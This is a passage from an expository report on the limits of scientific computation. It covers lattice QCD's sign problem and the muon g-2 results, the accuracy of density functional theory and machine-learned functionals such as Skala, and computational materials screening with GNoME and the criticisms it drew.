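Both averages on the right are now ordinary ones, but the phases nearly cancel. The average phase shrinks as exp(−m⁴V), where V is the volume of space-time and m is a mass that sets how severe the problem is. If the average is 0.01 in some box, it takes more than 10,000 samples to tell it from zero, because each sample has size 1. In a box with twice the volume, the average is 0.0001, and it takes more than 100 million samples. This difficulty is called the sign problem. For cold, dense matter on lattices of useful size, Kanwar and colleagues judge that the field is many orders of magnitude short of meaningful progress.

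Physicists therefore know some parts of QCD much better than others. With equal numbers of quarks and antiquarks, det M causes no trouble, and lattice calculations have established that heated hadrons turn smoothly into a plasma of quarks and gluons. Physicists can extend such results to slightly denser matter by a series expansion, or by computing at imaginary values of the chemical potential (which controls the density) and extrapolating. Briceño describes direct simulation at high density as out of reach, and nobody yet knows whether the transition becomes sharp somewhere in that region.

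A similar problem prevents physicists from simulating a collision as it unfolds. Without the switch to imaginary time, every weight is a pure phase. The real-time problem grows with the number of grid points, so refining the grid makes it worse even in a box of fixed size.

One possible remedy is to shift the integral over gluon fields into the complex numbers. Cauchy's theorem guarantees that a suitable shift leaves the answer unchanged, and the shift can make the average phase larger. Physicists have tried this mostly on simplified theories. A quantum computer could avoid sampling because it would evolve the quantum state directly. *Sign Problems in Quantum Field Theory* (2020) argues that such a machine would also avoid the nucleon's noise problem entirely. Using quantum computers for QCD at high density remains a prospect.

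### Frozen topology and learned samplers

Critical slowing down, the extra updates that hybrid Monte Carlo needs on finer grids, looks easier to fix. The number of updates rises very steeply for some properties, most of all for topological charge, a whole number that counts how many times the gluon field twists around itself. Small, smooth changes cannot alter it. On a coarse grid a twist can slip between the points, but on a fine one this almost never happens, and a program may spend its whole run on fields with the same charge. The usual error estimate is based on the scatter among the samples, so it can miss the resulting error.

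Kanwar and colleagues stress that the slowing comes from the local way in which programs update the field, which an algorithm can in principle change. One candidate moves the long waves in the field faster than the short ones. In *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier*, Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues (2022) report early signs that it may greatly reduce or even eliminate the slowing in small volumes. Past progress gives some grounds for hope, since they estimate that over almost 40 years better algorithms have added about as much each year as Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

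Learned samplers replace the chain of small updates. A neural network called a normalizing flow transforms a field of simple random numbers in one pass into something like a QCD field. The network's design lets the program calculate the probability q(U) of producing the field U. The program then divides the correct weight, exp(−S(U)), by q(U), and this correction makes the final average exact however poor the network is.

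A poor network still wastes samples. Physicists measure the waste by the effective sample size, the fraction of raw samples that count as independent. If a network reached 0.9 on a small block of lattice, and a large lattice behaved like 100 such blocks, the fraction would fall to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Training also takes computing time before the network produces any useful fields, so the method saves time overall only for projects that need many fields.

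As of late 2025, no machine-learning method of this exact kind was the default in large lattice calculations, partly because the standard AI toolkits do not fit the specialised programs that run lattice QCD across thousands of GPUs. The networks also seem to need the symmetries of QCD built in by hand, whereas AI developers have often done better by leaving such structure out and using more computation.

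### The muon's magnetism

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is a small magnet. The simplest theory sets its strength, g, at exactly 2, but short-lived particles in empty space raise it slightly. Physicists quote the excess as a_μ = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would contribute to it too, and in most theories the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to them as the electron. An experiment at Brookhaven measured a_μ to 0.54 parts per million, and the gap between its result and the theoretical prediction grew to about 3.5 standard deviations (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026, *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*).

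Most of the uncertainty in the theory came from hadronic vacuum polarization, in which a photon briefly turns into quarks and gluons. Physicists had long derived this term from the measured rate at which colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons. The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group, did so in its 2020 White Paper. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the White Paper's value as 6931 ± 40, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

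In 2020 the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration circulated the first lattice value with an uncertainty below 1%, which it published in 2021. The value was high enough to bring the theory close to the measured magnetism. Also in 2021, a new experiment at Fermilab confirmed the Brookhaven measurement. Either the lattice result or the collision data had to be wrong, and the case for new particles would weaken if the error was in the collision data.

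The full term is a sum over time separations. Errors from the grid spacing are largest at short separations, and errors from noise and the limited size of the box are largest at long ones, so other lattice groups first compared results for a window in between. *Hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to a_μ from functional methods* (2026) cites papers by several of these groups, including physicists in Mainz, the Extended Twisted Mass collaboration, the RBC and UKQCD collaborations, and a joint team from Fermilab Lattice, HPQCD and MILC. Their window results agreed with each other but not with the collision data. Several groups then completed the full sum, and the Theory Initiative's second White Paper, in 2025, used only lattice results for this term. Its value was 7132 ± 61, almost 3% above the 2020 value. Agreement had taken about five years from the first circulated result.

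Fermilab released its final measurement in 2025, using data taken between 2018 and 2023. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the combined experimental value of a_μ is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, and the White Paper's prediction is 116,592,033 ± 62. They differ by 0.6 times their combined uncertainty. Using the old collision-based value in the prediction would increase the difference to about 240 units, more than five times the resulting combined uncertainty.

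This match alone cannot prove the lattice value right, because an error in that value could hide the effect of a new particle. The agreement among lattice groups is better evidence, because they used different lattice equations and did not rely on the muon measurement. The measurement is still 4.3 times as precise as the prediction, so the calculation now limits the test.

Work since then has supported the lattice side. The team behind the 2021 result published a new calculation in *Nature* in 2026. The new calculation cut the uncertainty by a factor of 1.6 and agreed with experiment to within half a standard deviation, according to the Jülich research centre's press release, *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026). But it combined lattice results with selected collision data, so it was not a purely digital experiment. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues computed a smaller, related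 correction in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026). Their result differed by 4.6 standard deviations from the value based on collision data that leave out the CMD-3 experiment.

Much of the remaining puzzle comes from CMD-3, whose recent collision measurements conflict with all the earlier ones. The results varied so widely that the 2025 White Paper did not attempt an average. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) says the calculations seem to have ended one conflict and created another. More computing will not explain why the older detectors found lower rates. Physicists at the Belle II experiment in Japan are analysing new collisions, and a planned experiment at CERN, MUonE, would measure the disputed term independently by scattering muons off electrons.

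### The dispute over rooted staggered quarks

The muon calculations also bear on an older argument about the staggered method of putting quarks on a grid. Putting quarks on a grid creates unwanted copies of each one. The staggered method takes relatively little computing but leaves four copies where there should be one. If the four were identical, their combined determinant would be a single quark's determinant raised to the fourth power, and taking the fourth root would give the right answer. On a real grid the copies differ slightly, so the root is not exactly the determinant of any single quark.

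When DeTar and Gottlieb presented results from this method in 2004, Herbert Neuberger of Rutgers University objected that they had not mentioned the root. In *More on Numerical Lattice QCD* (Neuberger, 2004), he called the root "an unfounded artificial suppression" of quarks and argued that no effective theory described simulations that used it. He wanted physicists to wait a few years until they had enough computing power to use equations that need no root and preserve chiral symmetry, which relates left-handed and right-handed quarks.

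Defenders of rooting reply that the differences between the copies vanish as the grid spacing goes to zero, so the root becomes correct in that limit. They use an extended theory, staggered chiral perturbation theory, to correct for the copies at finite spacing. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the limit leads to QCD, and running the same rooted program on a faster machine cannot prove that it does.

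More computing power can make the shortcut unnecessary, as Neuberger expected, but the alternative still requires much more computation. Domain-wall quarks preserve the symmetry closely but need a grid with a fifth dimension. Based on operation counts from Boyle and colleagues, using 16 layers in that dimension takes about 18 times as much arithmetic per lattice point as staggered quarks each time the program applies the Dirac matrix. Eighteen years after Neuberger's letter, American particle physicists were still using both methods extensively.

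The muon results are a practical test of rooting. The Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal and MILC teams used rooted staggered quarks, while the Mainz, twisted-mass and RBC/UKQCD groups used equations without the root. The two sets of results agree in the intermediate window, which suggests that any error from rooting there is small compared with the 3% gap in dispute. This agreement does not prove that rooting works for every quantity.

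### How FLAG grades results

For many quantities, there is no laboratory value to show which lattice group is right. The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), a panel of lattice physicists, regularly reviews the published calculations and combines the reliable ones. It grades each calculation on the main sources of error, including the extrapolation to zero grid spacing, the approach to the real quark masses and the size of the box. A green star means good control of an error, a green circle means a reasonable attempt that leaves room for improvement, and a red square means neither. FLAG leaves any calculation with a red square out of its averages, however small its quoted uncertainty. Groups therefore earn better grades by using their computing time on several spacings and volumes instead of on one very long run. The grades do not cover whether the underlying equations are valid, so a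 critic like Neuberger can remain unpersuaded by a rooted calculation that earns a star in every category.

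## The accuracy limit of density functional theory in quantum chemistry

Chemists start from laws as well established as QCD, but most have no method comparable to the lattice physicists' finer grids for bringing a calculation closer to the truth. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists knew all the laws behind "the whole of chemistry", but that these laws led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (the University of Rochester reproduces the passage). He called for practical approximate methods.

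Chemists and solid-state physicists now use density functional theory (DFT) more than any other method, according to *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026). Nobody knows the exact form of one term in DFT, so every calculation approximates that term and carries the resulting error.

### Why exact solutions grow exponentially

The unknown in Schrödinger's equation is the wavefunction, which depends on the positions of all the electrons at once, with three coordinates for each. If a program stored its value at ten points along every coordinate, one electron would take 1,000 numbers, and each additional electron would multiply that by 1,000, so the ten electrons of a water molecule would take 10³⁰. Real programs store wavefunctions far more efficiently, but the computation needed for an exact solution still rises exponentially with the number of electrons (Luise,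 Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*).

Chemists therefore start from the simpler Hartree–Fock method, in which each electron moves in the average field of the others. This leaves out correlation, the way electrons avoid one another from moment to moment. Coupled-cluster theory restores most of it by letting electrons jump into empty orbitals (an orbital is the wave pattern of a single electron). One version, CCSD(T), treats jumps by one or two electrons in full and estimates the effect of jumps by three. For ordinary molecules, chemists usually judge other methods against CCSD(T).

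The running time of CCSD(T) rises as the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so doubling the molecule multiplies the running time by 128. The running time of standard DFT rises as the third power, so doubling the molecule multiplies it by about 8. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore treat a molecule ten times as large with DFT but only 2.7 times as large with CCSD(T). If chips kept improving as fast as they have for lattice QCD, chemists using CCSD(T) would wait more than 17 years to double the size of their molecules. Some newer versions of CCSD(T) lower the exponent by treating distant electrons more roughly, which adds another error.

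CCSD(T) starts from a single arrangement of electrons in orbitals, so it also becomes unreliable, even for small molecules, when several arrangements matter about equally. Chemists call these cases multi-reference. They include stretched bonds and many compounds of transition metals such as iron.

### Two small molecules where calculation corrected experiment

For small enough molecules, calculation can rival experiment in accuracy. The simplest test is the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule, H₂, into two atoms. *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (2026) traces calculations of this energy back to work by James and Coolidge in 1933–1935. In 1960, Kołos and Roothaan used a supercomputer, and theory seemed to agree perfectly with experiment. Kołos and Wolniewicz then added small corrections for relativity and for the electrons' interaction with light. They got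 36,117.4 cm⁻¹ (a unit of energy used in spectroscopy), which was about 4 cm⁻¹ above the measured value.

The gap was only about a hundredth of a kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), the unit chemists use for reaction energies. But the calculated binding was stronger than the measured binding, and apart from the small corrections, the method could only underestimate it, so a more complete calculation would have widened the gap. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg measured again. For ordinary hydrogen he could set only an upper and a lower bound, but *The dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (1970) gives the upper bound, 36,118.3 cm⁻¹, as probably close to the true value. That was much nearer to the calculated value than the old measurement was.

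Experiment later corrected theory in turn. *Dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule at 10⁻⁹ accuracy* (2018) reported a measurement that disagreed with the newest calculation. One suspected cause was that theorists, in working out the smallest corrections, had underestimated how far the electrons lag behind the moving nuclei. In 2019, a better calculation and another measurement agreed to about four parts in ten billion.

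The error was easier to see for methylene, a short-lived molecule of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. Herzberg had concluded from its spectrum that the three atoms lie in a straight line, but in 1960 Foster and Boys computed a bent shape with an angle of 129°. Course notes from the University of Iceland recount that by the late 1960s experimenters and pen-and-paper theorists both favoured the straight shape, and that some chemists cited the Foster–Boys result as a sign that solving Schrödinger's equation numerically for molecules was hard or even impossible. Magnetic measurements in 1970 showed that the molecule is clearly bent, and the revised experimental angle was about 136°, about 7° wider than the calculated one.

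Neither the hydrogen case nor the methylene case involved DFT. The hydrogen molecule has two electrons and methylene has eight, few enough for the computers of the 1960s to handle with wavefunction methods. A typical drug molecule has a few hundred electrons.

### From the wavefunction to the density

DFT replaces the wavefunction with the electron density n(r), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point r. The density depends on only three coordinates, no matter how many electrons the system has. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that, for a system in its lowest energy state, the density alone determines all its other properties.

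The proof is short. Suppose that two different arrangements of nuclei, with electric potentials v and v′, had the same density n, and call their lowest energies E and E′. The wavefunction of one system always gives too high an energy when someone uses it for the other. (This assumes that each has only one lowest state.) So

E < E′ + ∫ (v − v′) n dr

E′ < E + ∫ (v′ − v) n dr

Adding the two lines gives E + E′ < E + E′, which is impossible. Two arrangements of nuclei therefore cannot share a density, so there must be a rule, called a functional, that turns a density into an energy. Apart from the attraction of the nuclei, this rule is the same for every molecule and material. The proof shows that the rule exists but gives no formula for it.

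Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham made the theorem usable in 1965. They imagined electrons that do not interact with each other but have the same density as the real ones, and split the energy into four parts:

E[n] = T_s[n] + ∫ v n dr + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

T_s is the kinetic energy of the imaginary electrons. The integral is their attraction to the nuclei, and E_H is the electric repulsion within the cloud of charge. A program can compute all three. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, contains everything else, including correlation, and it is the unknown term. The orbitals φ_i of the imaginary electrons satisfy

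(−½∇² + v + v_H + v_xc) φ_i = ε_i φ_i, with n = Σ |φ_i|²

where v_H and v_xc are the potentials that follow from E_H and E_xc, and ε_i is the energy of the orbital. The potentials depend on the density, which depends on the orbitals, so the program works in a loop. It guesses a density, computes the potentials, solves for the orbitals and adds up their squares to get a new density. It stops when the density no longer changes. The exponent of 3 comes mostly from the matrix operations that find the orbitals.

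### The ladder of approximations

E_xc is a small part of the total energy, but so are the energies of chemical bonds. Theorists have written hundreds of approximations to it, which John Perdew arranged on what he called Jacob's ladder. On the lowest rung, the contribution of each point depends only on the density there. The next rung, the generalized gradient approximation (GGA), adds how steeply the density changes. The best-known GGA is PBE, from 1996. Meta-GGAs add the local kinetic energy of the orbitals. Hybrids, such as B3LYP, mix in some Hartree–Fock exchange energy, which raises the exponent to 4. Double hybrids also use the empty orbitals, which raises it to 5 or more.

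More computing power reduces the other errors in a DFT calculation. Programs build orbitals from a limited set of mathematical functions, the basis set, and add up energies on a grid of points. A larger basis set and a finer grid bring the answer closer to the exact solution of the program's equations. But those equations contain an approximate E_xc, so the answer converges to a slightly wrong value.

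*Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) shows both kinds of error in one set of tests of Skala, a recent functional from Microsoft. For 13 forms of ice, a larger basis set cut the average energy error from 21.35 to 1.16 kJ/mol (about 5.1 to 0.3 kcal/mol). For all ten simple solids tested, the computed spacing between atoms was too small, whichever numerical representation was used. A larger basis set reduced this error for diamond but increased it for silicon.

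Unlike DFT, coupled cluster can be improved step by step toward the exact answer by fully treating jumps by three, four and more electrons. Computing time then grows as the 8th power of the molecule's size for three electrons and the 10th for four, so few chemists go that far. Moving up the DFT ladder also takes more computing and often helps, but no theorem guarantees that the next rung will be more accurate for a given molecule.

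Programs that solve the same approximate equations now agree very closely. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 programs, with 40 choices of basis set or simplified atomic core. Each program computed how the energy of 71 elemental crystals changes with volume. Results from recent programs differed about as much as results from different high-precision experiments do, which had not been true five to ten years earlier.

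This verified the programs, but it did not validate PBE, which they all used. PBE predicts band gaps poorly, for example. A band gap is the energy an electron in a solid needs before it can carry current. For 15 materials that Pototschnig and colleagues list, PBE underestimates the gap by 1.18 eV on average, roughly silicon's entire band gap.

### What an error of 1 kcal/mol does

Chemists usually define chemical accuracy as an error below about 1 kcal/mol. The reason is that rates and equilibria depend exponentially on energy. If a computed energy barrier is wrong by ΔE, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of

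exp(ΔE / RT)

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. At 25 °C, RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the rate by a factor of e^1.69, or about 5.4. The same factor applies to an equilibrium, for example to how many drug molecules bind to a protein.

The table gives benchmark errors, in kcal/mol, from Luise and colleagues. The overall figure is a weighted average over GMTKN55, a collection of 55 test sets for molecules without transition metals. The weights keep reactions with large energies from dominating, so the average is useful for ranking functionals but can't be read directly as a typical error. The last column converts the average barrier error into an error in the reaction rate at 25 °C.

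| Functional | Year | Rung | Overall | Splitting molecules into atoms | Reaction barriers | Error in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | 1998 | GGA | 8.35 | 7.56 | 7.84 | 560,000-fold |
| B97M-V | 2015 | meta-GGA | 5.56 | 2.87 | 4.15 | 1,100-fold |
| r²SCAN | 2020 | meta-GGA | 7.25 | 3.88 | 7.01 | 140,000-fold |
| B3LYP | 1994 | hybrid | 6.38 | 3.21 | 5.10 | 5,500-fold |
| M06-2X | 2008 | hybrid | 4.83 | 3.02 | 1.22 | 8-fold |
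| ωB97X-V | 2014 | hybrid | 3.96 | 2.82 | 1.69 | 17-fold |
| ωB97M-V | 2016 | hybrid | 3.23 | 2.08 | 1.33 | 9-fold |
| Skala-1.1 | 2026 | learned | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 19-fold |

The overall error of hybrid functionals fell by half in the 22 years between B3LYP and ωB97M-V. Theorists achieved this by writing better formulas and fitting them to more reference data. Computing power helped indirectly by producing many of the reference energies.

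r²SCAN is the newest hand-designed functional in the table, but it is less accurate on barriers than B3LYP because it contains no Hartree–Fock exchange. The functional with the best average accuracy is also not always the most accurate for a particular problem. On the relative energies of different C₆₀ carbon cages, ωB97M-V is off by an average of 11.85 kcal/mol, compared with 2.40 for B3LYP.

DFT is more useful than the last column suggests. Chemists often want to know which of two similar reactions is faster, and much of the error cancels because it is the same for both. Less of it cancels when a project compares very different compounds. Luise and colleagues blame DFT errors for many of the failures when screening candidates are tested in the laboratory.

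### The dispute over electron densities

The exact functional would give both the right energy and the right electron density. In 2017 Medvedev and colleagues argued in *Science* that approximate functionals had improved on both until the early 2000s, after which their energies kept improving but their densities got worse. They blamed the decline on functionals with many adjustable numbers that developers had fitted to energies. If they were right, benchmark errors fell partly because of good fitting, and the newer functionals might fail on unfamiliar molecules.

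The evidence came from 14 atoms and ions. Kepp (2017), in *Density Functional Theory is Not Straying from the Path*, objected that the comparison took density errors from these systems but energy errors from general benchmarks of varied molecules. The results also depended heavily on which systems were included. Six of the 14 had only two electrons, and leaving them out raised the average density error of Hartree–Fock from 0.92 to 1.81 on the scale used. Kepp also doubted that errors close to the nucleus of a very compact ion matter for chemistry. *Energy vs. density on paths toward more exact density functionals* (2017) adds that a functional can approach the exact one even if its energy and density errors do not shrink in proportion at every step.

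How much a poor density harms the energy is a question that theorists can answer separately. Write n for the exact density, n_a for the one that the approximate functional E_a produces, and E for the exact functional. The total error is then

E_a[n_a] − E[n] = (E_a[n] − E[n]) + (E_a[n_a] − E_a[n])

The first bracket is the functional's own error on the correct density, and the second is the error from using the wrong density. *Understanding and reducing errors in density functional calculations* (2012) found that the functional's own error usually dominates, but that the density error can dominate for electron affinities (the energy released when a molecule gains an electron) and for some ions and radicals in solution. The two errors can also partly cancel. For example, errors of +5 and −4 kcal/mol would give a total error of 1 kcal/mol, but chemists would have no reason to expect similar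 cancellation for the next molecule.

Medvedev and colleagues had a fair point that accurate energies do not prove that a functional is close to the exact one, but their evidence was too narrow to show that the whole field had gone backwards in ordinary chemistry.

### Functionals learned from data

A neural network might learn E_xc from accurate energies even if nobody can derive it. DeepMind published DM21 in 2021 to correct a known fault of ordinary functionals, which spread electrons too evenly between atoms when a bond stretches. Its training data included artificial systems with fractions of an electron, for which theorists know how the exact energy behaves. Luise and colleagues put DM21's overall error on GMTKN55 at 3.97, though it was trained on part of that benchmark.

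DM21 has seen little routine use, and *Position* (2026) lists the reasons. The self-consistent loop often fails to converge for transition-metal compounds, where chemists most need a better functional. For small molecules, DM21 can take longer than CCSD(T), the method it was meant to replace, and its jagged energy gradients make it hard to find a molecule's shape. Critics also found that roughly half of one important test set overlapped with the training data, and they suspected that the network had memorised the answers, which its developers dispute.

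Microsoft's Skala takes the same inputs as a meta-GGA, at between 10,000 and a million grid points for a typical molecule. A human-designed meta-GGA treats each point alone, but Skala also passes information between each point and a central point on the same atom, so the energy at one place can depend on the density elsewhere. In a test, sharing this information halved the overall error. On a GPU, Skala's exchange-correlation step takes at most 30% longer than r²SCAN's, while the hybrids Microsoft timed take three to six times as long as Skala.

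Luise and colleagues first trained the network on B3LYP densities, which take little time to produce, until its energies matched accurate reference values. They then let it run the self-consistent loop and trained it on the densities it produced. The densities improved along with the energies, judging by how accurately they gave the dipole moments (a measure of how unevenly charge is distributed) of 151 molecules. This offers some reassurance on the question Medvedev and colleagues raised.

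The reference energies come from calculations of CCSD(T) quality, mostly on small molecules. Skala-1.0 (2025) used about 150,000 of them and Skala-1.1 about 400,000. The largest group gives the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into atoms. Skala tended to perform worse where its training data had gaps. A version trained without slightly distorted molecules predicted molecular shapes no better than a GGA, so Microsoft computed about 20,000 such structures to fix this.

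Skala-1.1 reaches chemical accuracy on one demanding test, which measures how well it predicts the energy needed to split molecules into atoms. Its average error is 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 molecules that CCSD(T) handles well. Adding 17 multi-reference molecules raises the average to 1.23 kcal/mol, which implies an average error of about 4.6 kcal/mol for those 17. Microsoft left multi-reference molecules out of the training data because CCSD(T) is unreliable for them. Skala also has an average error of 12.68 kcal/mol on problems where an electron wrongly repels itself in the calculation, compared with 8.67 kcal/mol for M06-2X.

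Other researchers began to test Skala in 2026. Pöschel, Pototschnig and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC*, built it into a widely used program and reproduced Microsoft's benchmark error to within 0.012 kcal/mol, a good sign that the implementation is correct. Solids are a harder test, because the training data contain no crystals. Pototschnig and colleagues found that Skala gave good energies for ice and three molecular crystals. Its band gaps had an average error of 0.43 eV, about the same as those of common hybrids. But it placed atoms too close together in ten solids, including lithium chloride, whose computed crystal volume was about 9% too small. *Machine learning and density functional theory* (2022) had warned in a discussion of DM21 that functionals tend to become less accurate for molecules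 when they are designed to work for solids too. Retraining Skala on crystals will test whether this also happens with a learned functional.

Skala's accuracy also carries over only partly to excited states, in which light has lifted an electron to a higher orbital. *Beyond the Ground State* (Trushin and Kühne, 2026) compared Skala with three older functionals on 12 small molecules. For singlet states, in which the two unpaired electrons have opposite spins, Skala's average error was 0.17 eV, against 0.41 to 0.51 eV for the others. For triplet states, in which the spins are parallel, it was 0.06 eV, against 0.26 to 0.44 eV. But the hybrid functional PBE0 was twice as accurate for the gap between the two states, because it underestimated both energies by similar amounts. PBE0 was also more accurate when the electron moved from one part of a molecule to another.

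### Potentials trained on DFT

A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms, without modeling the electrons, so it runs far faster than DFT and can simulate many more atoms for much longer. Training one requires far more examples than training Skala, and only DFT can supply that many. The Open Molecules 2025 dataset, OMol25, contains at least 100 million calculations with ωB97M-V. *OrbitAll* (2025) reports that the dataset covers 83 elements and molecules of up to 350 atoms.

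*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) reports that the first potentials trained on the dataset approached or surpassed chemical accuracy for biological and small organic molecules. However, this accuracy was measured against ωB97M-V, the same functional used to generate the training data. A potential that reproduced that data perfectly would still be wrong by about 12 kcal/mol on C₆₀ cages.

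ωB97M-V slightly overestimates the weak attraction between neighbouring molecules, and *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) notes that a potential trained on OMol25 inherits this bias. The dataset also contains no crystals, so that study used the potential only for forces within each molecule.

Other errors arise because the potential does not represent electrons. In the OMol25 tests, errors reached 4–9 kcal/mol for adding or removing an electron, changing the electrons' spins, and forces between distant parts of a system. Some designs do not take the total charge as an input. *Generalization of Long-Range Machine Learning Potentials in Complex Chemical Spaces* (2025) points out that these give a molecule and its ion the same energy if the atoms are in the same places. Better designs can fix this without better reference data.

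Potentials greatly reduce the computation needed for each trial. To make them more accurate than today's DFT, chemists need better reference energies, and Luise and colleagues propose using Skala to compute these for molecules too large for CCSD(T). That could work for much of organic chemistry. But Luise's team says nobody can yet produce enough accurate data to train Skala itself for transition metals and other multi-reference systems.

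## Materials screening and the goal of halving development time

Materials scientists run DFT on hundreds of thousands of crystals. Its errors matter less in screening than in calculating reaction rates, because screening only has to identify which candidates are worth making. Researchers have now used computers to predict far more stable crystals than chemists have ever made, and American agencies have spent more than a billion dollars on a plan to halve the time a new material takes to reach the market. Materials science is therefore a good place to see what happens when the first stage of research becomes very fast but the later stages still require making materials in the lab and manufacturing them.

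### How a screening run works

A screening run begins with a list of candidate crystals. Most come from swapping an element in a known crystal for a chemically similar one. For example, replacing the phosphorus in K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ with arsenic gives K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂. A program can also generate candidates by placing atoms at random in a small repeating box. For each candidate, a DFT program shifts the atoms until the forces on them vanish and records the energy per atom.

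A compound can have a lower energy than its separate elements and still fail to form, because the same atoms might reach an even lower energy by splitting into other compounds. The convex hull is the lowest energy the atoms can reach at each composition, as one compound or as a mixture. Researchers keep the candidates that lie on the hull or just above it and filter them by a property, such as how easily lithium moves through them. A laboratory then tries to make and test the few that remain.

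Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element to zero. Suppose that chemists know one compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV per atom. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and 43 meV is about 1 kcal/mol.) A program proposes A₃B and computes an energy of −190 meV per atom. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over, which gives

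½ × (−400) + ½ × 0 = −200 meV per atom

A₃B is therefore 10 meV above the hull, and the calculation predicts that it will split into AB and A.

An error of 20 meV in the energy of A₃B could reverse that verdict, and so could an error in the energy of AB. If the true energy of AB is −370 meV, the mixture comes to −185 meV, and A₃B is stable by 5 meV. A missing competitor can make an unstable compound look stable. Suppose A₃B really has an energy of −210 meV and passes the test, but somebody later finds A₂B at −300 meV. Three quarters of the atoms in A₃B could then go into A₂B, for an average of −225 meV, and A₃B would be 15 meV above the new hull.

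Errors of this size are common. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) compared the stability of 31 compounds across three public databases. Fourteen were below the hull in one database and above it in another. Even for ZrPt₅Si, which is stable in all three, the margin was 42 meV in two databases and 22 meV in the third.

The hull also describes perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic compounds in a furnace, where heat favours disorder and two elements may share the same sites at random. If two elements share half the sites of a crystal equally, the disorder lowers the free energy by ½kT ln 2 per atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1000 °C this is about 38 meV, so the ordered crystal is stable only if order lowers the energy by more than that.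 Two of the three databases put an ordered form of Sc₂PdCu about 1 meV below the hull. When Di Gianluca's team melted the elements together, scandium occupied its own sites, but palladium and copper mixed.

### Databases and GNoME

The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) has about 200,000 entries for crystals that people have made. About 20,000 of those structures are stable according to DFT calculations. The Materials Project, AFLOW and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) computed the properties of known crystals and of many variants with swapped elements, and put the results online. Such work had raised the number of crystals computed to be stable to about 48,000 by the time Google DeepMind began a much larger search.

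*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes that search, called GNoME. The team trained a neural network on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project to predict a crystal's energy. They generated more than a billion candidates, used the network to select the promising ones and checked those with DFT. They added the new energies to the training data and repeated the cycle, for six rounds in all. At first fewer than 6% of the checked structures proved stable, and by the end more than 80% did. The number of DFT calculations per stable structure therefore fell from at least 17 to about 1.25.

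GNoME found 2.2 million structures below the hull of the earlier databases. Many of these competed with each other, so only 381,000 were left on the updated hull, bringing its total to 421,000. The new structures also pushed at least 5,000 older "stable" entries off the hull, as A₂B did to A₃B in the example.

One project increased the number of computed stable crystals almost ninefold, but it is harder to say how many of them can exist. Merchant's team recalculated part of the list with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional than the PBE it had used for the search, and 84% of the two- and three-element crystals stayed stable. The team also found that 736 of its structures matched crystals that other groups had made independently. These matches are good evidence that the method finds real compounds, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the other crystals.

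More recent generative models propose crystals directly instead of screening a list. The best known is Microsoft's MatterGen (2025), which researchers can steer towards a desired property. It proposed TaCr₂O₆, among other compounds, but Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

### Chemists' objections to GNoME

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, searched part of the GNoME list by hand for compounds that were new, believable and useful. They found "scant evidence" of any that were all three (*Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, 2024).

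Cheetham and Seshadri's main complaint about novelty concerned disorder, the mixing of similar atoms across the same sites in a crystal. GNoME lists TbSmSeO₂ as a new crystal with terbium and samarium on separate sites. The two elements have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a furnace they would almost certainly mix and produce an ordinary member of a known family. Separating similar atoms also lowers a crystal's symmetry, so the whole list can be checked for signs of this problem. About a third of GNoME's stable entries fall into four symmetry types that lack a centre of inversion. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common symmetry types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each.

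Some entries were hard to believe for other reasons. TbSmF₃₀, for example, contains fluorine molecules, some of them floating free in the crystal. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the list, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, promethium or plutonium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so a new actinium compound is unlikely to be used in industry.

Cheetham and Seshadri argued that a compound becomes a material only when it does something useful, and that nobody had shown a use for these compounds. Merchant's team had identified 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries, 25 times as many as an earlier search. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that the lithium conductors mentioned in the team's article contain ions that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at battery voltages.

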